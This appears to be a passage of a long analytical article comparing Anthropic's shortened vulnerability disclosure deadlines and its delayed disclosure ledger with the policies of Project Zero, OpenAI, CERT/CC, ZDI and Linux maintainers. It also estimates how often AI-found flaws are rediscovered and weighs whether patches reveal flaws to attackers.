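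A 45-day wait between a patch and the publication of details, as under the current policy, would explain only part of the gap. The 421 patches all date from August 26 or earlier, so the wait would have ended by October 10, but on November 2 the ledger still showed only 217 flaws as fixed. Unless Anthropic removed many of the others as duplicates or extended the wait, it was late in publishing details of about 200 patched flaws.

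The gap also undermines VulnCheck's claim that fixes have stalled. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between the August and November updates, but Anthropic's count of known patches rose by 208, or about three a day, nearly the same pace as between May and August. Since May, new reports have arrived more than six times as fast as new patches.

VulnCheck's own tally of CVE numbers is larger than the ledger's. Garrity searched CVE records, GitHub advisories and changes to the Linux kernel for flaws credited to Anthropic, and found 442, about 0.5% of the CVE numbers published in 2026. He knew of attacks using only two of them. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Garrity concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But private reporting is supposed to keep flaws from attackers until users have patches, so we would also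 expect few attacks if it had worked.

### The record under the 90-day deadline

In his June 9 analysis, Garrity found that the number of fixed flaws in the ledger had stayed at 27 since it opened. Ten unpublished findings had already passed the 90-day deadline, and 168 more would pass it within a month. He called that month the real test of whether Anthropic would follow its policy.

Anthropic did not pass it, at least on the ledger, which it did not update until about the end of August, about seven weeks after the last of those 168 deadlines. The update raised the number of fixed flaws from 27 to 202. Garrity noticed that the publication dates on the entries did not match the day they appeared, so anyone who relies on those dates will think Anthropic published sooner than it did.

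In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: the 90-day period had barely begun, some patches were hard to detect, and its reports were adding to the load on an overburdened system. It expected many more patches soon. By August 26, all 1,596 reports from before the May count were more than 90 days old. Anthropic knew of 421 patches and had withdrawn or merged 247 ledger entries. Even if all of those concerned the May reports, at least 928 of the reports were past the deadline with no known patch. Garrity's breakdown of the ledger had no category for flaws published without a patch.

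So maintainers had patched at most 31% of the remaining May reports by about the deadline. Vendors fixed 97.7% of Project Zero's reports in time, but those reports came from a small team of specialists and went mostly to companies with paid staff.

Not all of the 928 are dangerous flaws that Anthropic should have published. Of the May reports, 1,129 went out unchecked, and Claude had rated only 175 of those high or critical. Some will have been false alarms, others were duplicates, and a few maintainers may have had a 14-day extension. The number of real, serious flaws that were overdue is unknown. Anthropic acknowledged in its November announcement that its reports included some, but did not give a number.

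Anthropic also wrote in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview. This average can include only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported. The programme was also too young for any slow patches to appear in the figure, so it may make 30 days look more generous than it is. Anthropic has not published an updated average.

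The queue of unreported candidates has not shrunk either. In June, Garrity calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear it at the pace of its first 60 days. (He included reports it had already sent; without them, it is 2.2 years.) Since then, Anthropic's total has grown by about 21 reports a day, and almost 33,000 candidates remain. Reporting them all at that pace would take more than four years, or about two and a half if the pace includes reports that Anthropic later struck out as duplicates or withdrawals. Many candidates will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms and never need a report, but someone has to check them first.

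Many maintainers who missed the 90-day deadline saw no consequences, so it had little chance to put pressure on them. To enforce a 30-day deadline, Anthropic will have to publish more promptly than it has so far. After the August update, the next two that Anthropic mentions came on October 2 and November 2. If it keeps updating the ledger once a month, a flaw whose deadline passes just after an update will stay private for about 60 days.

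## How do other organisations' deadlines compare?

On November 13, 2026, three days before Anthropic's announcement, Google's Project Zero adopted a simpler rule, which Silvanovich calls "Full X". Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. X is now 90, and it will fall to 60 on February 2, 2027 and to 30 on January 3, 2028. Anthropic will reach 30 days for serious flaws a year sooner than Project Zero.

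### Project Zero's fixed date

Under the old "90 + 30" rule, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 90 led to publication on day 120. Project Zero now publishes on day 90 in both cases. A vendor that patches before day 60 has more time than it used to have to get the patch to users, and one that patches after day 60 has less. Project Zero dropped the 30-day wait after a patch because, in Silvanovich's view, attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once.

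In the image library example, publication on day 90 would come after even the slower phone owners had updated. Publication would come five days before the phone maker's update on day 65 under Full 60, and ten days before the volunteers' patch on day 40 under Full 30.

The two organisations' 30-day deadlines also mean different things. The table shows the day full technical details of a flaw would become public if Anthropic's post-patch wait runs in full and nobody gets an extension.

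| Patch released | Anthropic, serious flaw | Anthropic, other flaw | Project Zero, old rule | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Day 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Day 40 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Never | 30 | 45 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

If a flaw got a 14-day extension and was patched on the last permitted day, Anthropic would publish the details on day 74 for a serious flaw and day 89 for a minor one, the latter only a day before Project Zero's current deadline. Anthropic's rules are much stricter than Project Zero's for unpatched flaws in 2027, but from 2028 Project Zero's will be stricter for most patched ones.

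The new rule also ends Project Zero's 14-day grace period, which vendors used fairly often. Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 reports. Vendors fixed 1,629 of the flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, so only 60 became public without a patch. If vendors had worked at the same pace without the grace period, that number would have been 298, or 15% of the total instead of 3%. The increase would probably have been smaller, because vendors that expect 104 days have less reason to finish in 90. But some vendors release patches only once a month, and Project Zero introduced the grace period partly for them.

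If attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero publishes after seven days, as Anthropic does. It also publishes early if the vendor asks or if someone else has made the details public. It can delay publication to prevent harm on a very large scale, and has done so five times in 12 years. The longest delay was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which Project Zero kept private for 216 days. Two of the five delays were for flaws that attackers were already using, and Project Zero waited about 100 days to publish one of them, despite its seven-day deadline.

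Silvanovich wants both Project Zero and vendors to be able to automate the policy. The team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. It often had to write to a vendor more than once to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, which is hard to judge if, for example, the vendor has temporarily switched off the faulty code. Project Zero will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the publication date, so a program can calculate that date as soon as the report goes out.

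Anthropic sends far more reports, yet its rules require more judgement. Before it can set a publication date, someone has to find out how severe the maintainer considers the flaw and whether a patch is out. If the maintainer asks for more time, someone also has to decide whether the work is progressing. Anthropic fell behind on publication even under its old rules, which were simpler.

### OpenAI's open-ended policy

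OpenAI has no disclosure deadline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes a flaw only after the vendor or maintainer has explicitly agreed. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company set no deadline because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly.

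Anthropic also expected AI to find more flaws, but it concluded that deadlines should be shorter. OpenAI focused on how long a good fix takes, and Anthropic on how long a flaw stays secret. Both could be right on those points, in which case every deadline does some harm, either by exposing users before a fix is ready or by keeping them uninformed while attackers find the flaw.

OpenAI can publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainer is unreachable or has not acted with "appropriate diligence", or there is a disagreement about severity or patching. OpenAI decides when these conditions apply, so a maintainer cannot know in advance how long they have to fix a flaw. This avoids imposing an arbitrary date on a volunteer with a difficult bug, but it puts little pressure on a vendor that replies and does nothing. CERT/CC had the same problem before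 it adopted a deadline in 2000.

OpenAI does not appear to have settled on a disclosure deadline. In October 2026 it proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws that affect many products at once, but it was still asking maintainers, researchers and operators how long disclosure windows should run, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026).

The proposal grew out of a response to critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. In the first stage, maintainers and researchers build a fix and test it, partly by having AI models look for ways around it. In the second, they give selected organisations a head start so that, for example, a hosting company can test a workaround while a security company writes filters to block attacks. Governments join in the third stage, and more distributors and operators in the fourth. After the patch is out, the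 group helps operators install it and publishes guidance.

Maintainers have the final say over who learns of a flaw early, but every extra recipient could leak it. Under its more cautious 2025 rules, Project Zero normally refused to share reports with third parties because it had seen such arrangements raise the risk of leaks and slow down patches.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the PHP response took two months, which is longer than Anthropic's 30-day deadline even with a 14-day extension. For a comparable flaw, Anthropic would have to use one of its open-ended exceptions or publish while hosting companies were still preparing.

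### Deadlines from 7 to 120 days

CERT/CC's 45-day deadline used to end before Anthropic's, but it no longer does. Anthropic previously turned to a coordinator on day 30, so CERT/CC's deadline would have ended on day 75, before Anthropic published on day 90. Under the new rules, Anthropic turns to a coordinator on day 15, so CERT/CC would normally publish on day 60, after Anthropic has published on day 30 or 45. CERT/CC negotiates its dates with vendors when necessary, so it could adapt.

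The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that buys flaws from independent researchers, has the longest deadline. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days and allows extensions only in rare circumstances. But if a vendor doesn't reply after ZDI has tried every reasonable way to reach it, ZDI may publish after fifteen business days, or about three weeks. Anthropic would wait at least 30 days in the same situation.

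VulnCheck, whose researcher Garrity has criticised Anthropic's record, also gives vendors 120 days. ZDI's parent company can send its customers filters that block attacks on the same day it notifies the vendor, and VulnCheck can give its customers details of the flaw before the deadline. A long deadline is therefore less dangerous for these customers than for other users of the software.

The limit is much shorter on linux-distros, a private mailing list where people who find flaws warn the organisations that package Linux for their users. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* names Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu among the members. An early 2026 entry in the list's records, which Openwall publishes, mentions a maximum embargo, or period of secrecy, of 14 days. The entry concerns flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security component, that stayed private slightly longer. For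 the 44 reports that the list received from January to July 2025, Openwall calculated a median embargo of seven days and a maximum of 20.

Openwall's 14 days are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 30. Openwall asks finders to consider contacting the software's own developers before they write to the list, so that a fix is ready for the distributors. When finders do this, much of the work is done before the embargo starts.

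*Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes the rules for reporting flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Most flaws can stay secret for up to seven days, but finders must treat bugs found with the help of AI as public from the start. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, had suggested such a rule in May, in an email quoted in *Documentation* (Peisach, 2026). Finders send the fix and a description of it to public mailing lists, and send the steps for triggering the bug privately to the maintainers.

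If Claude finds a flaw in the kernel, Anthropic's 30-day deadline will make little difference, because the fix should be public almost immediately. Anthropic could still hold back its technical analysis for 30 days after the patch. That analysis normally includes steps for reproducing the flaw, which the kernel's developers never allow on their public lists.

| Organisation | Deadline | What triggers publication | Post-patch wait | Role of severity | Extensions |
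|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days | Deadline or patch | 30 days | Serious flaws get 15 days less | 14 days if work is progressing; more in hard cases |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Deadline | None | None | Very rare |
| OpenAI | None | Usually the maintainer's consent | None stated | A dispute can lead to publication | No deadline to extend |
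| CERT/CC | 45 days | Deadline | None stated | Especially serious flaws may come out sooner | Negotiable, mainly for hard changes |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Deadline, or failure to reach the vendor | None stated | Matters only after a faulty patch | Rare |
| linux-distros | 14 days at most | Agreed date | None stated | None stated | Small overruns occur |
| Linux kernel | Usually 7 days; none for AI-found bugs | Posting of the fix | Steps for triggering the bug stay off public lists | None stated | None stated |

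### Should serious flaws get less time?

Anthropic gives maintainers 15 fewer days to fix a high or critical flaw than a minor one, but its announcement doesn't explain why. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines because, she argues, it affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. A vendor may still reasonably decide not to fix a minor flaw, such as a crash that nobody can exploit.

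Her argument is stronger when an attack needs several flaws, because a flaw that reveals only a little of a program's memory may be the one the attackers still need. Rating each flaw separately can miss this. A single deadline also removes any reason to argue over ratings, or for a maintainer to choose "medium" to gain time.

The danger a flaw poses cannot by itself justify Anthropic's approach. Suppose one flaw could do ten times as much harm as another, and attackers are equally likely to find either. Each extra day of secrecy then causes ten times as much expected harm for the worse flaw, but so does publishing it before a patch exists. The two effects cancel out, so the best day to publish is the same for both flaws.

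Writing the patch, however, doesn't take ten times as much work. It makes more sense to ask volunteers to give up a weekend for a flaw that exposes millions of people than for one that crashes a program. If they can fix only one this month, it should be the one that exposes people. The best argument for different deadlines is that they help maintainers decide which work to do first.

Attackers also have limited time, so an attacker with a long list of possible flaws would presumably start with the ones that look most serious, as Anthropic does. Even if severity doesn't affect whether attackers find a flaw, it probably affects whether they build an attack.

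ZDI similarly varies its deadline according to risk when a vendor's first patch turns out to be faulty. The vendor gets 30 days for a critical flaw if attacks are under way or imminent. It gets 60 days for a high-severity or critical flaw if the first patch gives some protection and attacks are not imminent, and 90 days in all other cases. ZDI thus considers both how likely an attack is and how much damage it could do, whereas Anthropic considers likelihood only when it has evidence of active exploitation.

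In practice, Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about fewer flaws than one would expect from their arguments. Project Zero reports only serious flaws, and vendors have rarely disputed its assessments. Most of these flaws would fall under Anthropic's 30-day deadline, so by 2028 both organisations would treat them in much the same way. Anthropic also reports many less serious flaws, so it has more to gain from ranking flaws by severity, but maintainers disagree with Claude's ratings so often that the ranking is unreliable.

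Other finders' deadlines can also undo any order that Anthropic's deadlines create for fixing flaws. If Anthropic reports a medium-severity flaw and ZDI reports a critical one to the same maintainer on January 4, 2027, Anthropic's deadline is February 18 and ZDI's is about May 4. A maintainer who works strictly by deadline would fix the less dangerous flaw first.

### The EU's 24-hour reporting duty

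Finders set all these deadlines themselves, but some companies also have legal reporting duties. The main one comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which covers manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws in their products since September 11, 2026. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Most of the Act's other requirements start on December 11, 2027.

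The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They do not automatically become public, though the manufacturer must also inform affected users. The duty does not apply to Anthropic when it finds a flaw in someone else's product, or to volunteers who give away a library outside any commercial activity. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties.

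In the image library example, the phone maker would have to report a flaw that attackers were exploiting in its phones, even though the volunteers wrote the faulty code. If it first learned of the attacks from Anthropic on January 4, 2027, its early warning would be due on January 5 and its fuller notification on January 7. Anthropic's seven-day deadline would run until January 11. If Claude had found the flaw but nobody had used it in an attack, this rule would not require the phone maker to report it.

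The phone maker would also need a reliable record of when it learned of the attacks, because the 24 hours start then. *The EU Is About to Make Linux's Vulnerability Management Problem Harder* (Bar, 2026) gives the new reporting rules as one reason companies now need evidence of how they handle flaws as well as patches.

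## Are other people now likely to find the same flaw?

Anthropic's main reason for shortening its deadlines is that flaws no longer stay secret for months. In its November announcement, Anthropic wrote that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that it was seeing more rediscovery as models improved. It didn't give current or earlier rates of rediscovery, or explain how it counts rediscoveries. Silvanovich made much the same claim for Project Zero, also without a number.

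Whether rediscovery justifies a 30-day deadline depends on how common it is. If hardly anyone else finds a flaw within three months, keeping it secret for that long is fairly safe.

### A simple model

The rediscovery rate is the share of flaws that someone else independently finds within a given period, usually a year. The simplest assumption is that a second finder is equally likely to turn up on any day, however long the flaw has stayed hidden. If second finders turn up at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within t years is 1 − exp(−rt).

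If others find 90% of flaws within a year, then exp(−r) equals 0.1 and r is about 2.3. Ninety days is about 0.247 of a year, so the chance of rediscovery in that time is 1 − exp(−2.3 × 0.247), or about 43%. In 30 days it is about 17%.

| Share that others find within a year | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 13% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 15.7% |
| 90% | 17.2% | 43.3% |

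If other people find 6% of the same flaws within a year, they will find only one more in every hundred during the 60 days that Anthropic has cut from the deadline, compared with 26 more if they find 90% within a year.

Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so outsiders don't find them all at the same rate. If 20 of 100 flaws were so easy that outsiders found them all on day 7, and outsiders found the other 80 at a rate of 5% a year, they would know about 20 flaws by day 30 and 21 by day 90. The constant-rate model, fitted to the same 21 flaws on day 90, would put the number on day 30 at only 8. In this example, a 30-day deadline is too late to warn users before outsiders find the easy flaws, but outsiders would know about each one for 23 days before users did, instead of 83 days under a 90-day deadline.

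A second person who finds the flaw may also be harmless. If attackers do a tenth of all the searching, the chance that one of them finds a given flaw is under 6% in 90 days and about 2% in 30 days, even when 90% of flaws are found again within a year. Nobody knows what share of the searching attackers do, because they don't report what they find.

### Estimates from before AI

Researchers published two very different estimates in 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examines a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits were for flaws that had no public patch when a team of specialists found them. Ablon and Bogart thought the collection resembled what a sophisticated government might hold.

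Ablon and Bogart checked which of these flaws had since become public, and imagined an owner who discarded those in regular rounds. The median share that had become public since the previous round was 5.76% for yearly rounds and 0.87% for rounds every 90 days. Over all 14 years, the share was about 40%.

The yearly figure depends heavily on the method. From 127 of the same exploits, Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. They assumed a constant rate, so this average implies that about 13% become public each year, more than twice the 5.76% figure. One likely reason for the difference is that 5.76% is the median of yearly results that varied a great deal, so a few years with many discoveries barely affect it.

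Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports instead. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the records of four open-source projects, and found that two different parties had reported the same flaw in 340 cases, or 12.7%. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was only 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, but that project kept poor records of duplicates. For example, it credited only one of the two groups that found Heartbleed, its most notorious flaw, within days of each other in 2014.

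The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only when the flaw became public, so they missed any government or criminal who found it and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery when the developers received a second report of the flaw, even if one of the two reports came from Google's own automated testing.

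The flaws were different as well. Ablon and Bogart suggested that people who build private exploits look for different flaws than public bug hunters do, and use different techniques. Many bug hunters use fuzzing, feeding a program large amounts of junk data until it crashes, and people who run similar fuzzers tend to find the same bugs. Claude's findings are probably more like the bugs found by fuzzing, because Claude also searches automatically and other people can run similar tools on the same code. The higher estimate is therefore the better starting point.

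Herr and colleagues also recorded when the duplicates arrived. Someone else had reported 6.9% of Chrome flaws within a month and 9.5% within three. If the same yearly total had built up at a constant rate, those figures would have been about 1% and 3%. Nearly three quarters of the second finders who reported within three months therefore did so in the first month, before a 30-day deadline would have expired. The pattern for Android was similar.

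The true pattern is probably less lopsided, because duplicate reports largely stop once a patch comes out, so anyone who would have found the flaw in the third month is not counted. For the same reason, the overall rates are likely too low.

Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties that pay people for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that it had received duplicate reports for 16.9% of flaws in its most severe class, 28.1% in the next and 25.8% in the third. This is some evidence against Silvanovich's view that severity has no effect on whether attackers find a flaw. If other people find less serious flaws more often, that is a reason to give those flaws a shorter deadline, but Anthropic gives them 15 days more.

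### Duplicate reports in 2026

Two people now report the same bug to the Linux kernel's private security list on a daily basis, according to Willy Tarreau, a programmer who follows the list. He wrote in a comment, which Willison (2026) republished on April 3, that such duplicates had "never happened before". He also wrote that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, but had received five to ten a day since January, most of them correct.

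Other developers soon confirmed this on a public mailing list about open-source security. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the Linux company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issue while it was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, replied that the kernel received duplicate reports within the few days it took to merge a fix (greg k-h, 2026). Because of this experience, the kernel's rules require finders to treat AI-found bugs as public. According to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day".

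Some of this is because more people are searching. The list gets more than ten times as many reports as it did two years ago, so it would get more duplicates even if each searcher were no more likely than before to find a particular bug. But the cause doesn't matter to someone deciding how long to keep a flaw secret, because a hundred mediocre searchers can be as likely to find it as one excellent searcher.

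In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) wrote that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once. That is far more than the 12.7% in the 2017 data, but it is a maintainer's rough impression and covers valid bugs of every severity. The fairer comparison may be with Bugcrowd's less severe classes, where more than a quarter of flaws already had duplicates before language models could find any.

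Bagnall also gave no time period. If other people report a third of the bugs within 90 days, a constant-rate model implies that they report about 13% within 30 days. If that takes a year, they report 3% within 30 days and just under 10% within 90. A third within 90 days would be a serious problem for a 90-day deadline, but a third within a year is no worse than Chrome's record from before AI.

Some maintainers have decided they don't need a precise rate. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation wrote in April that he was tempted to treat every flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop keeping them secret. Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) replied in the same discussion that the maintainers of the kernel and of three DNS servers (programs that look up internet addresses) seemed to agree.

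One developer, Greg Dahlman, disagreed. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports his point that an embargo of at most 14 days is far shorter than the time it takes to train a model. A secret flaw that a maintainer discusses with a model is therefore unlikely to reach anyone else through the model before the embargo ends. This is a good answer to the fear of leaks, but it doesn't address the duplicates on the kernel's list, because two people can find the same flaw with the same model without any leak.

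The case in that article's headline is weaker evidence than it looks. In May, a developer published a kernel attack that exposed Dirty Frag, a flaw still under embargo. The developer had spotted the problem by reading a public change to the code, without using AI.

### Do different models find the same flaws?

According to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*, Linus Torvalds blamed duplicate reports on "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Anthropic makes the broader claim that when one model finds a flaw, another model searching for flaws is likely to find it too.

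In at least one clear case, another company found the same flaw as Anthropic. Garrity noted in June that AISLE, a security company that uses its own AI system to look for flaws, found a vulnerability in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity also noticed several entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger for which the patch seemed to be older than Anthropic's report. The maintainers may have found those flaws themselves, or someone else may have told them.

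In all these cases, someone else knew about the flaw before Anthropic's deadline started. If a flaw waits 60 days for human review and then gets a 30-day deadline, it stays unpublished for 90 days after Claude finds it. At a rediscovery rate of 90% a year, the chance that someone else finds it in that time is 43%. For the flaws in Anthropic's backlog, faster reporting would reduce this risk, just as a shorter deadline would.

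The ledger doesn't show how common such cases are, because Anthropic groups them with other entries as "withdrawn". Even if all 419 withdrawn entries on November 2 were rediscoveries, they would make up only about 7% of the ledger, excluding Anthropic's own duplicates. That figure would miss flaws that someone else reported after Anthropic did. Anthropic could produce a much better estimate by asking maintainers whether and when anyone else had reported the same flaw to them.

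*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews what was publicly known in June about Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published it, tracks AI progress. It considered the model's practical gain in finding flaws unclear, but judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks that use them.

Across 21 large organisations, newly recorded high- and critical-severity flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and Epoch AI thought older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them.

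Epoch AI's best example was curl, a program for transferring data that many people had checked with other AI tools before Mythos Preview got to it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, which suggested to Epoch AI that the earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview would have. AISLE has also claimed that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as achievements of Mythos Preview. The curl result is more convincing, because recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it, and AISLE sells a competing product.

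This scepticism about Mythos Preview supports Anthropic's case for shorter deadlines. If older and cheaper models can find most of the same flaws, so can many other people. But those people still have to pay for the search. If nobody else spends money on searching a project, its flaws may stay secret for a long time, however good the available models are.

### How quickly do other models catch up?

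The most useful models for attackers are those with open weights, which anyone can download and run without a company watching for misuse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one of them, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the center judged the model to be about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier, in February.

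If open models are four months behind the newest Claude model, and Anthropic promptly reports a flaw that only that model can find, even the old 90-day deadline would pass before open models could find it. The danger comes from flaws that older models can also find, and from people who use other companies' best models.

The gap may have narrowed since then. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it then released them under a licence that lets anyone use them. Anthropic evidently considers the model relevant, since its page on the new deadlines links to a post about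 GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities.

CyberGym is a poor measure of rediscovery, though. As Epoch AI explains, a model gets a description of an old flaw and has to write code that triggers it. The model doesn't have to discover the flaw itself. Epoch AI also suspected in June that the best models were already close to the highest score the test allows, in which case the test can no longer separate them. The CyberGym result shows that people with an open model can do a great deal with a flaw once they know about it, but it doesn't show how often they would find the same flaws as Claude.

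### What is secrecy still worth?

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that private reports have lost much of their value. Valsorda used to lead the security team for Google's programming language Go, and taught new colleagues that they owed reporters a quick and courteous answer, because a reporter was giving them a rare insight and time to fix the flaw before attackers learned of it. Now maintainers and attackers can both get that insight from a language model, and attackers don't need to wait for anyone to publish it. The effort needed to sort real flaws from false alarms is still scarce, and Valsorda thinks a stranger's report helps little with that.

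He admitted in a footnote that not quite everyone could run such a model in June, but he expected open models to catch up in one to three months. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about two months later.

Taken literally, his argument goes further than Anthropic's. If attackers can find a flaw whenever they like, 30 days of secrecy protects users little better than 90 days would, and publishing the details gives attackers little new information. The kernel's developers have more or less adopted this position.

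But attackers who could find a flaw may not have found it yet. Valsorda suspects that they have the same trouble with false alarms as everyone else. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's real advantage was probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. Someone with a weaker model may have the right flaw in a list of a thousand suspects and never check it. Anthropic's own queue of unchecked candidates is far longer than that. When Anthropic publishes a confirmed flaw with steps to reproduce it, it does this sorting for attackers too.

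An attacker who has identified a real flaw must still build the attack. In Ablon and Bogart's collection, this took a median of 22 days, long enough that many attackers who found a flaw after Claude did would not have an attack ready before a 30-day deadline. That protection is disappearing, since building attacks is the skill in which Epoch AI found the clearest progress.

The attacker also has to look at the right project. Nearly all the duplicates that maintainers describe come from the kernel, Samba and other prominent software, which many people now scan with the same few models. Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects, and some of them must be more like the image library with its three volunteers. Perhaps nobody else will scan that library with a model all winter, in which case its flaw could stay secret for 90 days with little risk, whereas in the kernel even 30 days may be too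 long. Anthropic sets its deadline by how severe a flaw is and doesn't consider how many other people are searching the same code.

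## Does a patch give the flaw away?

If nobody else is searching a project, a flaw in it can stay secret for months, but only until the maintainers release a patch. Anyone can then compare the old code with the new. In the invented image library, the new version has one extra line, the size check that was missing. A programmer who sees that line knows what was wrong and where.

The patch also narrows an attacker's search to a flaw that the maintainers took seriously enough to fix. Attackers have studied patches for this reason for decades, but it used to take skill and time. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) describes AI agents that read through a project's changes until they find one that looks like a security fix, then use it to work out the flaw.

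### Fixes that anyone can read before the release

Many open-source projects write their code in public, so a fix can be visible before users can get it. Suppose the image library's volunteers post the new line for review on day 36 and release the corrected version on day 40, but the phone maker's update doesn't come until day 65. An attacker who watches the project has 29 days while every phone is vulnerable.

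The exposure lasts longer if a project supports several versions and its maintainers forget to copy the fix to one of them. The researcher Roi Nisimi calls this a backport gap. According to *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), such gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, thinks he saw attackers react to a fix before its release. The flaw was in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers, and let visitors request files outside the folder a site meant to share. CIRCL (2026), a computer security centre in Luxembourg, dates the private report to August 11 and the public fix to August 14. The corrected version came out about a week later. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) writes that his website began receiving requests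 that matched the flaw about ten minutes after he posted the fix for review. He concluded that automated programs were watching public code.

The ten-minute timing is striking but could be a coincidence. Scanners have sent requests of this kind to web servers for many years, and Madhavapeddy doesn't report how many his site received on an ordinary day.

PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, compares maintainers who know of a flaw to the Allies after they broke the German Enigma cipher. Acting on decrypted messages could reveal that the cipher was broken, so the Allies sometimes left intelligence unused. Maintainers have less freedom to hold back a patch, because someone else may find the flaw in the meantime.

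### A "false sense of secrecy"?

Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full details, but Silvanovich argues that this kind of wait no longer works. She assumes that no time passes between patch and attack, which she calls a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of what attackers do. On that assumption, the wait hides little from attackers and can endanger users by creating "a false sense of secrecy". A company that believes the details are still private may delay an update it would otherwise install that night.

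Anthropic has not answered this argument. It cut the wait from 45 days to 30 in November, but its reasons, faster fixes and more rediscovery, mainly concern unpatched flaws. It is unclear why Anthropic kept 30 days if it thinks attackers can read patches at once, or why users should have 15 fewer days if it thinks attackers can't.

Project Zero doesn't fully follow its own argument either. If a vendor patches a flaw on day 10, Project Zero now normally keeps the details private until day 90. If keeping them private after a patch did nothing for users, Project Zero could publish them with the patch. A fixed date is easier to automate and rewards vendors for patching early, but that reward matters only if secrecy still protects users.

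A wait still protects against attackers who lack the skill, tools or patience to study patches. Schneier's 2001 argument applies here, because the danger rises most when unskilled people can attack too. A full report with steps for reproducing the flaw makes an automatic attack tool easier to build, though it isn't one itself.

Withholding the details also makes defenders' work harder. A security team can use them to write a filter that blocks the attack, search its records for earlier break-ins, or decide whether its systems are affected. Without them, a large company can have a model study the patch, as an attacker would, but a hospital with two IT staff probably won't, so it may know less about the flaw than the people attacking it. Anthropic makes an exception for defenders only when attacks are already under way.

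A good public notice at the time of the patch would prevent much of the harm, but notices are also running late. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a CVE number, up from two or three days, so he releases fixes marked "CVE-PENDING" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company that chooses updates by CVE number could miss such a fix for most of Anthropic's 30 days, even though an attacker could already find the flaw by reading the code.

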